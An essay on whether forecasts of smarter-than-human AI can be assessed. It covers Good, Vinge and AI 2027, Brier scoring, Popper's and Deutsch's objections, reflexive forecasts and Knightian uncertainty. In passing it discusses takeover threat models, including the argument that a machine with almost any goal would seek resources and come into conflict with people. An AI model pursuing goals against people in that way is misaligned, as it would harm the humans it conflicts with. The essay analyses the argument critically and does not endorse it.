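# Can forecasts of smarter-than-human computers be assessed when the future of technology is open?

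## What is being forecast, and what would it mean to assess it?

Forecasts of smarter-than-human computers are claims about whether and when machines will exceed human intelligence, and what the world will be like afterwards. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and novelists have all made them. The forecasts usually concern a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so nobody can check claims about it by examining one.

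### From Good to the present

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

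In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He gave the event its popular name, the Singularity, because he thought existing models of human affairs would fail beyond it. Vinge cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To be less vague than they had been, he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

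In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, dates he derived from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to Wikipedia's synopsis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom left open whether human-level machines would take years, decades or centuries, and argued instead about what would follow once they existed.

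Forecast dates now range from 2027 to never. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean an AI so good at research that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has a median of 2050 for a different target. Anyone persuaded by the mathematician Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, whose arguments against machine minds Vinge took seriously enough to cite, may expect that smarter-than-human computers will never arrive.

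Part of this spread comes from people forecasting different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, but definitions vary. The panel with the 2050 median was forecasting, roughly, a machine that beats top-decile experts across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold for the arrival of superintelligence. Two forecasters whose dates are twenty years apart may therefore disagree about what will happen, or may only be defining the term differently.

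### Forecast, projection, scenario, vision

Writers on this subject also make different kinds of statement in the same tone. A forecast commits its author to what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. For example, in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. This report calls a forecast science-driven when the forecaster derives the number from data, an explicit model or the elicited judgement of specialists. The label refers only to the number's source and does not guarantee its quality.

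A projection commits its author to much less, because it states only what follows if certain assumptions or trends hold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one example. It estimates the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, called the uplift, and calculates how long (uplift − 1) takes to double. It then extends the curve to the uplift expected from an AI that can replace the engineers. If, to use invented numbers, uplift is 1.5, the target is 5 and the doubling time is six months, then the excess over 1 has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or eighteen months. That result follows from the assumptions, but whether the doubling time will stay at six months and whether 5 is the right target are matters of judgement. The projection becomes a forecast only when somebody asserts that those assumptions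 are right.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and its author need not call it probable. Planners use scenarios under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. In the best-known recent example, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate the arrival of superhuman AI step by step, with two alternative endings, and acknowledge that they depict one of many possible futures.

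A vision is a picture of a far-reaching future, hoped for or feared, that influences what people pay attention to and do now. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes a hopeful one, in which superintelligent machines guided by human interests end disease, ageing and death. People can find such a vision attractive, and fund research because of it, without having any view on how likely it is.

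Vinge combined a forecast, a projection, a scenario and several visions in a few pages. His forecast was a window of 2005 to 2030, which he based largely on a projection of steady improvement in computer hardware. In his scenario, the Singularity never comes because engineers cannot automate the design work that better hardware needs, and the hardware curves level off in the early 2000s. He ended with visions that ranged from human extinction to a universe "filled with benevolent gods". A reader who finds the hardware projection convincing can easily become as confident in the visions, for which Vinge gave no data.

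A single number can be misread in the same way. Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as the authors' expected date. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. The median falls after the mode when a distribution has a long tail of later years. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years, the mode is 2027, but the odds of arrival pass one half only in 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander had already described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures he considered plausible would move more slowly. Anyone who marks the authors wrong because 2027 passes quietly will be scoring a forecast that they did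 not quite make. The misreading is understandable, though, because *AI 2027* opens with "We predict" and states predictive accuracy as its goal.

The AI Futures Project has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a vision in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project describes the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. Yet the scenario also contains the claim that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive American and Chinese action.

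### Possible, by a date, with these effects

Forecasts of smarter-than-human computers often combine three claims: that such machines are possible, that they will arrive by some date, and that their arrival will have certain effects. These claims need different evidence. Arguments about possibility concern brains, computation and physics. Dates depend on money, hardware, research progress and political decisions. Claims about effects are conditional, so they can be true even if the machines never arrive, just as "this bridge would collapse under a tank" can be true of a bridge no tank ever crosses.

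Good's paper shows why the separation matters. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine he expected, which counts against his judgement of timing but neither refutes nor supports his argument for an intelligence explosion. People make the reverse mistake at least as often, when they hear a good case that superintelligence would be dangerous and come away believing that it is near.

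A single "probability of doom" hides disagreements about the separate claims behind it. Suppose one reader gives 0.95 to the possibility of smarter-than-human machines, 0.4 to their arrival by 2035 if they are possible, and 0.25 to catastrophe if they arrive by then. Her probability of arrival by 2035 followed by catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.1. Another reader gives 0.95, 0.1 and 1, and gets the same product, but thinks arrival by 2035 is less likely and that catastrophe would be certain to follow. The first reader would want to know what makes an arrival go well, while the second would want only to prevent it.

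### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a probability can be neither simply right nor simply wrong, unless the probability was 0 or 1. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. One who gave it 0.3 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Saying 0.5 every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

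Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is q and announces p, she expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. She expects a worse score if she raises her forecast to sound bold or lowers it to sound prudent.

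Calibration is a narrower measure, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without much insight. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who is also calibrated, but can tell most wet days from dry ones and so says 90% or 10%, averages a better score of 0.09.

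Checking probability forecasts against frequencies requires many events. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred independent events, usually between about 60 and 80 of them will happen, so a count of 50 would be strong evidence that the forecaster is poorly calibrated. With only one event, a calibrated forecaster who gives it 70% will still see it fail to happen three times in ten. The first arrival of superintelligence is one event. Asking a thousand experts about it does not help, since the same outcome settles all their answers, and Avin points out that the estimates in such a survey could all be flawed in the same way.

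A single outcome still carries some information. If the event happens, it favours the person who said 0.9 over the person who said 0.3 by three to one, which is useful evidence but well short of proof. For some forecasts, though, the outcome carries no information. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and that forecast will score 0.25 either way.

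### Four ways to assess a forecast

One can still assess a forecast by scoring it once the outcome is known, checking the track record of its author or method, examining its argument and inputs, or testing what it implies for the near term.

Scoring a forecast afterwards requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it came true. The predictions for the coming twelve months in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* end with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, the report does not define AGI. Its previous ten predictions were specific enough for its own graders to count two hits, five partial hits and three misses. A conditional forecast also can't be scored if its condition fails. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but governments might impose one because they believed the forecast. Forecasters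 call the effect of a forecast on the events it forecasts reflexivity.

A forecaster whose main claim has not yet resolved may have made other claims that have. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' expectations with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is evidence of who has predicted the recent trend well, but eighteen months of steady improvement may be little guide to who can foresee a break in it. Todd also had a stake in the result, having argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he judged his own forecasts too slow as well.

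Checking a forecasting method's record requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a base rate, and this choice can determine the result. Vinge's forecast could be classed with extrapolations of computing trends, such as Moore's law, or with predicted dates for thinking machines. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls Moore's law a highly successful model but judges the predicted dates unreliable. The paper also gives a reason to expect even able people to judge these dates poorly, which is that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and predicting when the first thinking machine will arrive has neither feature.

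Armstrong and colleagues recommend restating a forecast in its most reasonable falsifiable form and then looking for assumptions that its author left unstated. Vinge's forecast, for example, depends on how far computers were from matching the brain. He reported that some researchers at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain, while others thought the gap might be as large as ten. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about fifteen years, and closing a gap of ten takes about fifty. The same trend thus leads to 2007 or to 2042, depending on a fact about neurons that nobody had established. Vinge also assumed that suitable software would follow the hardware. Armstrong and colleagues would ask whether producing that software takes "grind", which effort and money deliver fairly predictably,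 or insight, which, like the proof of a famous conjecture, cannot be scheduled.

This kind of inspection requires access to the evidence. The forecasts for 2027 rely heavily on a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's estimate, although they can follow the reasoning from it to the forecast date.

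Finally, a forecast about 2030 usually has implications that can be tested much sooner. Many of these tests use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the growth implied by the *AI 2027* scenario with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. He found that the horizon at an 80% success rate had grown far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario required. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to conclude that reality was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both may be correct, because Naam looked at the length of task AI can finish in OpenAI's everyday research, while Lifland and colleagues looked at how much AI accelerates progress at Anthropic,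 which has not published comparable data. A near-term test is only as good as the link between what it measures and what was forecast, and the forecasters have yet to agree on which measure matters more.

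## Does an open future rule such forecasts out?

Scoring, track records, inspection and near-term tests are all based on the assumption that someone could forecast the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Some philosophers and scientists argue that nobody can forecast an event that depends on future discoveries. If they are right, comparing the evidence for 2029 with the evidence for 2050 is pointless, because nothing anyone knows today could support either date.

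### Popper's argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws or rhythms that a scientist can use to predict its course. Marx was his chief example. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper claimed to have refuted historicism on strictly logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through the argument line by line.

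Popper's first premise was that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Hardly anyone disputes this, and McDonough gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example. Popper's second premise, which he called the decisive step, was that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could write out a theory due to be discovered in 2050 would already have discovered it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, so there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicists are attempting something impossible.

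McDonough illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who compared population growth with a finite supply of resources and forecast mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births.

Popper conceded that his case for the decisive step fell short of a logical proof. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said he had such a proof in separate work, which he published only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*. The proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that computes its own output for next year has to go through the steps that lead to that output, which takes at least as long as producing it. A second, faster machine might predict the output in time, but there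 is no one outside humanity with more scientific knowledge to predict ours.

The preface also contains a large exception that people who cite Popper against forecasting tend to leave out. He accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and denied only that history can be predicted in so far as new knowledge will influence it. In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, most predictions in natural science have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and modern society is none of these.

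Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe an early example of this mistake. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended it to human thought. He concluded that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil goes further with his law of accelerating returns, tracing it back to the Big Bang and calling the Singularity our destiny. Perone brought Popper's charge against Kurzweil in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), but objected to the claim that such predictions are scientific, not to people making them.

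Fisher and Severini call people who think a technological transformation of humanity is inevitable "strong transformationalists", and those who think it is only likely "weak" ones. Popper's argument seriously weakens the strong view, but someone who gives a 50% chance to an event before 2029, and revises that figure as new evidence comes in, does not claim to know a law of history.

### Prediction and prophecy

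The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who calls himself a Popperian, would judge the weak version more harshly. In an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he explained that someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could supply energy. Even if a magician had told the forecaster that nuclear power was coming, Deutsch adds, the forecaster might have predicted that the world would burn much less fossil fuel after 1950 and that the climate would be safe. That would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power. Deutsch's sense of knowledge includes moral and political ideas, which are just as hard to anticipate.

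Deutsch calls a statement about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. He calls it prophecy if the speaker claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Astronomers predict the orbit of Mars, though even that prediction would fail if our descendants learned how to move the planet and decided to do so. Deutsch holds himself to the same standard. When Walker reminded him of a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* about humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, he answered that if he had said people would solve the problem "within X years", he had prophesied and should not have.

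By this standard, nearly every dated forecast of AGI is prophecy. Attaching a probability does not change this. In a passage quoted on the personal website noah's notes, Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that the creation of new knowledge will significantly affect. He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, but he accepts that astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit Earth.

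Deutsch's objection applies only to the date a forecast gives. He has long argued that AGI is possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. But he denies that anyone can say when people will find out how to build it.

### Knowing that, without knowing how

Popper and Deutsch argue that because we cannot know the content of a discovery in advance, we cannot estimate when a capability will appear. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives reasons to doubt this inference. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without any idea of how to make a television set. The article's main and more basic objection is that Popper's decisive step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then of course nobody has it. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell his class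 that they cannot know the answers to questions whose answers they do not know, but this leaves open whether the exam contains any such questions.

This complaint weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to, since the article itself concedes that unforeseen discoveries will very probably influence history. But it does make his argument empirical, because his conclusion now depends on how often discoveries have surprised people. Discoveries surprise people to different degrees, from those nobody expected to those that arrive more or less on schedule.

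Scientists have occasionally foreseen the content of a discovery. In the 1840s the astronomers Adams and Leverrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet had to be, and an observer in Berlin then found Neptune there. They could make the discovery on paper because existing theory already implied it.

Deutsch's own examples do not fit his distinction neatly. He praised to Walker a book in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. Deutsch considered Amalrik only five years out, or seven if one counts to the dissolution in 1991, and excuses the error because Amalrik had explained why the system could not last. Yet the fall of the Soviet Union depended on political ideas that nobody had in 1970 and on the decisions of people not yet in office. Amalrik also expected a war with China to bring the end,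 and no such war came. He was right about the event and roughly right about the date, but wrong about the mechanism, which a rational forecaster could not hope to manage under Deutsch's strict rule. Amalrik may have been lucky. But if a good explanation can justify a rough date for the end of a superpower, it is hard to see why one could never justify a rough date for smarter-than-human computers.

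AGI today also differs from nuclear power in 1900. Forecasters then had no concept of nuclear power, so they could not judge how likely it was. AGI is closer to television, because people can already describe it, if not very precisely, and human brains show that some physical system can do what the description requires.

A small calculation shows how someone might estimate the timing of unknown discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each well-known open problem in a field has had an even chance of a solution within ten years, and that the problems are independent. If AGI needs one more discovery of this sort, its ten-year chance is 0.5. If it needs three, the chance is 0.5³, or 0.125. If it needs none, and money and engineering will do the rest within the decade, the chance is 1. A forecaster who gives these three cases weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 arrives at

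0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.54

without describing a single discovery. So the logical objection fails. But a colleague who thinks three missing discoveries much more likely, and uses weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, gets about 0.33 from the same record. How many discoveries are missing is itself something nobody will know until people have made them. Deutsch is right that no explanation currently fixes those weights, and a forecaster who announces 0.54 owes an account of where they came from.

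### Possibilities nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman raises a different worry in *Reinventing the Sacred* (2008) and later work. He argues that nobody can state all future possibilities in advance. One of his examples is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that keeps a fish from sinking or floating up. He says it evolved from the lungs of early fish. A biologist watching those fish could have studied their lungs for years without listing buoyancy control as a possible future function. Once swim bladders existed, they created further possibilities, such as bacteria living inside them. Kauffman makes the same point about technology with a screwdriver. People can use one to turn screws, open paint tins, wedge doors or spear fish, and there is no complete list of its uses or any procedure that would generate one.

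This is a problem for probability because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so the forecaster needs to know what all the outcomes are. A roll of a die has six, but an energy forecaster in 1900 who gave coal 0.7, oil 0.2 and water power 0.1 would have left no probability for nuclear power.

The usual repair is to add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of, say, 0.1. The probabilities then add up to 1, but Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising them in light of evidence, requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if each possibility were true. If coal were to dominate, one would expect new mines, but nobody can say what to expect if "something else" were to dominate, because the phrase doesn't specify what that would be. So there is no way to tell how far the evidence should raise or lower its probability.

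This problem largely doesn't affect forecasts of arrival dates. "By 2035", "from 2036 to 2060" and "later or never" cover every case, and exactly one of them will be true, however the machine is built. A life insurer does the same when it divides its customers into those who will die before seventy and those who will not. An insurer in 1970 had never heard of AIDS, but every customer who died of it still belonged to one of the two groups. The insurer's estimated death rates could still be badly wrong. A complete list makes it possible to state probabilities that add up, but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The list is also complete only if the words describing the machine keep their meaning, so that people in 2035 can agree on whether it has arrived.

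No comparable list exists for the consequences. "Humanity is extinct by 2100" and "humanity is not extinct by 2100" cover every possibility, but the second includes a world without disease, a permanent dictatorship, a world much like the present one with better software, and an unknown number of conditions that nobody has named. Any division fine enough to describe what life would be like needs a "something else" category, and in a world transformed by superintelligence that category might deserve most of the probability. A 20% chance of doom therefore does not imply an 80% chance of paradise.

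### Vinge's wall

Vinge thought that people could not foresee what would happen after the Singularity. They can dimly foresee the consequences of an ordinary invention because people like themselves will be using it. After the Singularity, minds greater than ours would make the discoveries and the decisions, and a forecaster would have to be as intelligent as such a mind to predict exactly what it would do. This repeats the decisive step in Popper's argument, with the added difficulty that the future knowledge would belong to something that may think in ways we cannot follow.

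His limit applies to what comes after the Singularity, but he also accepted uncertainty about how it would arrive. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 he was surer that the Singularity would come than of the technical process that would bring it about, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and did not matter. Apart from his closing visions, he said nothing about what would follow.

Chess illustrates a good reply to the strict form of Vinge's claim. An amateur cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she would be playing at that level too. She can still predict with great confidence that she will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has used examples like this to argue that one can foresee the outcome a superior intelligence will bring about without foreseeing how. The amateur's prediction depends on knowing what the grandmaster is trying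 to achieve. If she did not know whether he was playing to win, to draw or to entertain a child, she could not predict the result from his skill.

Confident utopias therefore rest on an assumption about goals. Someone who says that superintelligence will cure ageing assumes that it will try to, or that its owners will ask it to and it will obey. Many pessimists say they don't need such an assumption. They argue that almost any goal is easier to pursue with more resources and without interference from people, so a machine with almost any goal would come into conflict with us. If that argument holds, it gets past Vinge's wall without anyone having to guess the machine's goal. But it still assumes that the machine will pursue some goal single-mindedly and on a large scale, and that whatever people learn about building such machines in the meantime will not change this. These are also claims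 about future systems and future knowledge, so confident pessimists face the same difficulty at a different point in their argument.

Vinge's claim does not make the two outcomes equally likely, either. Not knowing what would follow smarter-than-human computers is no reason to give each outcome a 50% chance, since one could as easily divide the possibilities into five and give each 20%. If Vinge is right, neither utopians nor pessimists can justify being confident. But one can still think that the probability of extinction is well above zero, because his argument gives no reason to put it near zero.

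### Forecasts that people act on

A third kind of openness comes from human choice. Governments could ban the research or companies could stop funding it, and either may do so because of forecasts they have read.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked and revised, describes how the observation became a shared roadmap. By 1994 the American semiconductor industry was using it as the baseline for its official technology plans. A chip company that expected its rivals to keep up with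 the predicted rate over the next two years had to invest enough to do the same, and so did its equipment suppliers. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

The industry therefore helped make the curve accurate, so its accuracy supports extrapolating other trends less than people often suppose. But expectation alone could not have kept the curve accurate, since engineers still had to find ways to make smaller transistors, and those transistors had to be physically possible.

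Something similar may be happening with AGI. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would drive development forward, because superintelligent machines would give such an advantage that people would do anything to have them first. This is the best argument for treating human choice as minor in the forecast. If everyone who might stop has a reason to go on, their freedom to stop changes little. Fisher and Severini argue that this competitive pressure exists largely because people believe AGI is coming and will be transformative. A company that thought AGI was a fantasy would feel no need to build it first. On their view, Vinge's claim helps create the race that he offers as evidence for it. Both accounts may be true, and they would be hard to tell apart from outside, since companies that expect AGI soon would spend heavily under either one.

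Other forecasts fail because people act on them. McDonough suggests that this happened to Marx, since capitalists could read his account of the faults of capitalism and change their practices in time to avoid a revolution. Marx did not intend this, but people who publish warnings usually do. Programmers spent the late 1990s repairing computers that would otherwise have misread the year 2000. Most systems worked on 1 January, and it is still hard to say how much of the danger was real. If a warning about superintelligence persuades governments to act, it will be just as hard to say how real that danger was.

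In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that, under some conditions, a forecaster can allow in advance for the reaction to her forecast. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.6 if nobody says anything, and that governments, frightened by an announced probability p, act to lower the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. If a forecaster announces 0.6, the chance falls to 0.3 and her forecast is wrong. If she announces 0.4, the chance becomes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and her forecast is correct.

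This works because the reaction is smooth. Suppose instead that governments do nothing until the announced probability reaches 0.5, and then adopt a treaty that cuts the chance from 0.6 to 0.2. The true chance will be 0.2 if she announces 0.5 or more, and 0.6 if she announces less, so no number she publishes will be right, even though she knows everything about the situation. Political decisions often have thresholds, such as the majority needed to pass a vote in a parliament.

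### If governments slow it down

Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by stating what will happen under each choice and leaving the choice open. Popper thought scientific predictions normally took this conditional form. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts because an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether she could change that chance.

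An ordinary, unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a chance of 0.5 without a deliberate slowdown and 0.1 with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely, her overall figure is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.38.

Someone who agrees with her on everything technical but thinks a slowdown is 80% likely gets 0.18. The two forecasters disagree only about politics, but their overall figures, published together, look like a disagreement about computers.

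A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition fails, because nobody will learn what would have happened had it been met. If governments slow development in 2028, a forecaster who gave a probability of 0.5 assuming no slowdown could have given 0.9 or 0.05 without affecting her score. A forecaster who is nearly certain whether a slowdown will happen can therefore give any probability for the other case with little risk to her score. But a government deciding whether to slow development needs the probabilities both with and without a slowdown, because the benefit of acting is the difference between them.

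Even an accurate pair of conditional forecasts can mislead that government. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the alarming one, catastrophe has a 40% chance, and a slowdown would halve it to 20%. In the calm one, the chance is 4%, and a slowdown would halve it to 2%. Governments can see which situation they are in, and they slow down 80% of the time in the alarming one but 10% of the time in the calm one. Catastrophe then follows 18% of slowdowns and about 10.5% of the cases without one. A careless reader of these correct forecasts would conclude that slowing down is dangerous, although it halves the risk in both situations. Catastrophe follows slowdowns more often because governments slow down mostly when the danger is already high. To isolate the effect of the slowdown, a forecaster has to ask what would happen if governments slowed down for reasons unconnected with the danger,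 and no real case will ever settle that question for superintelligence.

On smaller matters, forecasters can ask hundreds of conditional questions, score the answers to those whose conditions come true, and give more credence to the high scorers' answers to the rest. The scores are evidence about the forecasters, and this evidence weakens as the questions become less like the ones scored.

### Does a precise probability mean anything here?

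Everyone in this dispute can agree that the future of AI is uncertain, but they disagree about whether it makes sense to express that uncertainty as a probability such as 0.38.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds or get them from a long record of similar cases, as with dice or house fires, and uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual to have such a record. In *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, that this relation often has no numerical value, and that some probabilities cannot even be ranked against each other. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention as examples of matters about which "we simply do not know".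 The first superintelligence would be an unprecedented invention, so it seems to be the kind of case Knight and Keynes had in mind.

Subjective Bayesians, who follow Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, reply that a probability measures how strongly a person expects something, as shown by the bets she would accept, and is not a property of the invention. Their main argument is about consistency. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 that smarter-than-human computers will arrive by 2035 and 0.7 that they won't, and treats these as fair prices in dollars for tickets that each pay a dollar if correct. She will buy both tickets for $1.10, but exactly one will pay out, so she will lose ten cents whatever happens. She can rule out guaranteed losses like this only if her probabilities obey the usual rules. The argument applies to unique events as well as dice, and doesn't depend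 on a record of similar cases.

Avoiding a sure loss does very little to make a forecast accurate, though. Someone who gives 0.001 to arrival by 2035 and 0.999 to the alternative is just as safe from a sure loss as someone who gives 0.5 to each. The argument also assumes that a forecaster must name one price at which she would either buy or sell. A cautious person might buy the ticket for arrival by 2035 at twenty cents or less, sell it at fifty cents or more, and decline to trade in between. She is also safe from a sure loss. Her attitude is best described by a range, 0.2 to 0.5, and philosophers and statisticians have worked out rules for reasoning with such ranges.

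Bayesians answer that people who decline to give a probability still have to act as though they had one. Suppose a government refuses to spend a billion dollars on a safeguard that would prevent a trillion dollars of damage if AGI arrived by 2035, and would otherwise be useless. If the government cares only about expected cost, it has acted as though the chance were below one in a thousand, whether or not its ministers believe in probabilities. Bayesians say it is better to state the number openly so that people can argue about it. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to give a number is neutral. It is a weaker argument for precision, because the ministers only need to judge whether the chance is above one in a thousand, and the cautious trader can do that with her range of 0.2 to 0.5.

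Deutsch's objection goes further than Knight's. He accepts Bayes' theorem and the ordinary uses of conditional probability, but rejects the idea that knowledge consists of degrees of belief. He thinks many arguments that come with Bayesian numbers are good but don't need the numbers. Walker raised with him the economist Ken Binmore's point that Savage himself thought his theory sensible only in a "small world", where people can consider the consequences before they act. In a "large world", such as high finance, they have to deal with each problem as it arises. Deutsch took a small world to mean one with a finite list of possibilities, so that ruling one out leaves fewer to consider.

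On that understanding, fixing a definition and three periods can make the question of when AGI will arrive a fairly small world. What happens afterwards belongs to a large world, where a probability of paradise to two decimal places has no clear meaning. For dates, a range of probabilities is probably the more honest way to report what anyone knows, but the Brier score needs a single number, and a forecaster whose range is wide enough can never be wrong. Someone who gives AGI a 0.4 probability of arriving by 2035 will score 0.36 if it does and 0.16 if it doesn't, while no outcome could count against someone who answers, as Keynes did, that we simply do not know.

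## When would a forecast count as having come true?

To compute a Brier score for "AGI by 2035", somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Nobody has said how to decide this for "AGI 2027", the last prediction in Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. As Lee points out, the report has a sensible rule for predictions with several conditions: graders must check all of them, not just the easiest. The rule doesn't help with a prediction that states no conditions. At the end of 2027, a grader who favoured either outcome could choose a definition of AGI that produced it, without breaking any rule.

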